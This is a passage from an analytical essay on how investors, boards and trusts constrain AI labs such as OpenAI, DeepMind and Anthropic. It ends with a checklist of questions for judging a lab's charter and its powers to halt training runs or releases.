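None of the investors or their nominees is known to have used a formal power for safety. The two clearest uses of power over a chief executive or a release came from people on a nonprofit's board, whose duty was to its mission. This suggests that a person's legal duty and powers matter more than how worried they are. But timing may explain some of the difference, since DeepMind's board had nothing dangerous to stop before 2014, while OpenAI's committee oversees some of the most capable models in the world.

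The personal ties were also short-lived. No director in the table whose dates are known stayed for five years, and a sale, a quarrel, a marriage or a new job was enough to end a tie. A trust or committee can replace its members, so it is more likely to still exist when a lab builds a dangerous model.

Anthropic's early investors explain little of its conduct in 2026. In February it dropped its commitment to pause. On 7 April, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, it published a 244-page system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview but refused to release the model broadly. In both months Tallinn was a shareholder and the trust was in place, and Moskovitz had given away his shares the year before, so something else must account for the difference. Perhaps Anthropic held Mythos back because it could demonstrate the danger and partners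 could help reduce it, but dropped the commitment to pause because keeping it threatened the company's position in the race.

The table can't show which kind of tie works. The companies share many of the same people, so the rows are no more independent than the names around Anthropic were. There is no early AGI company without a worried backer to compare them with. Cautious founders may also attract worried investors, in which case the investors contributed little to that caution. Registers and court files rarely record the private conversations in which an investor talked a founder out of something.

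Even the better-defined group of companies with guardians is tiny. Gioino counts three that have ever let guardians override investors (Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic) and judges that the structure has failed or lost its force at two of them. The chance of exactly two failures in three is 37.5% if such structures fail half the time and 38.4% if they fail four times in five. These chances are almost equal, so an outsider can't tell from the record which failure rate is right.

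### Questions to put to a lab's documents

A charter, a prospectus or a safety policy will usually tell an outsider more than a list of investors. These questions are a reasonable place to start:

1. Who can stop a training run or a release, how many votes does it take, and which document grants the power?
2. Who appoints those people, and who can remove them? If the chief executive's allies can do both, the power is weak however broad it looks.
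3. What has to happen before the power applies, and who decides that it has happened? This was a weak point of DeepMind's ethics board.
4. What would end the power? Look for minimum shareholdings, stock market listings, supermajority votes and clauses that let the holders give it up.
5. Who can go to court if the company ignores it, and would that person's job or fortune depend on the company?
6. What do the holders see, and when? An Anthropic employee has said that the trustees receive reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before the company goes ahead with a release. An outsider could ask whether they have enough time and expert help to find a mistake in one.
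7. Can the holders speak publicly, or do confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements stop them?
8. What else ties them to the company, such as shares, contracts, relatives, grants or the prospect of a job there?
9. Has anyone used the power? If so, how long was the delay, what changed because of it, and what did it cost the company?
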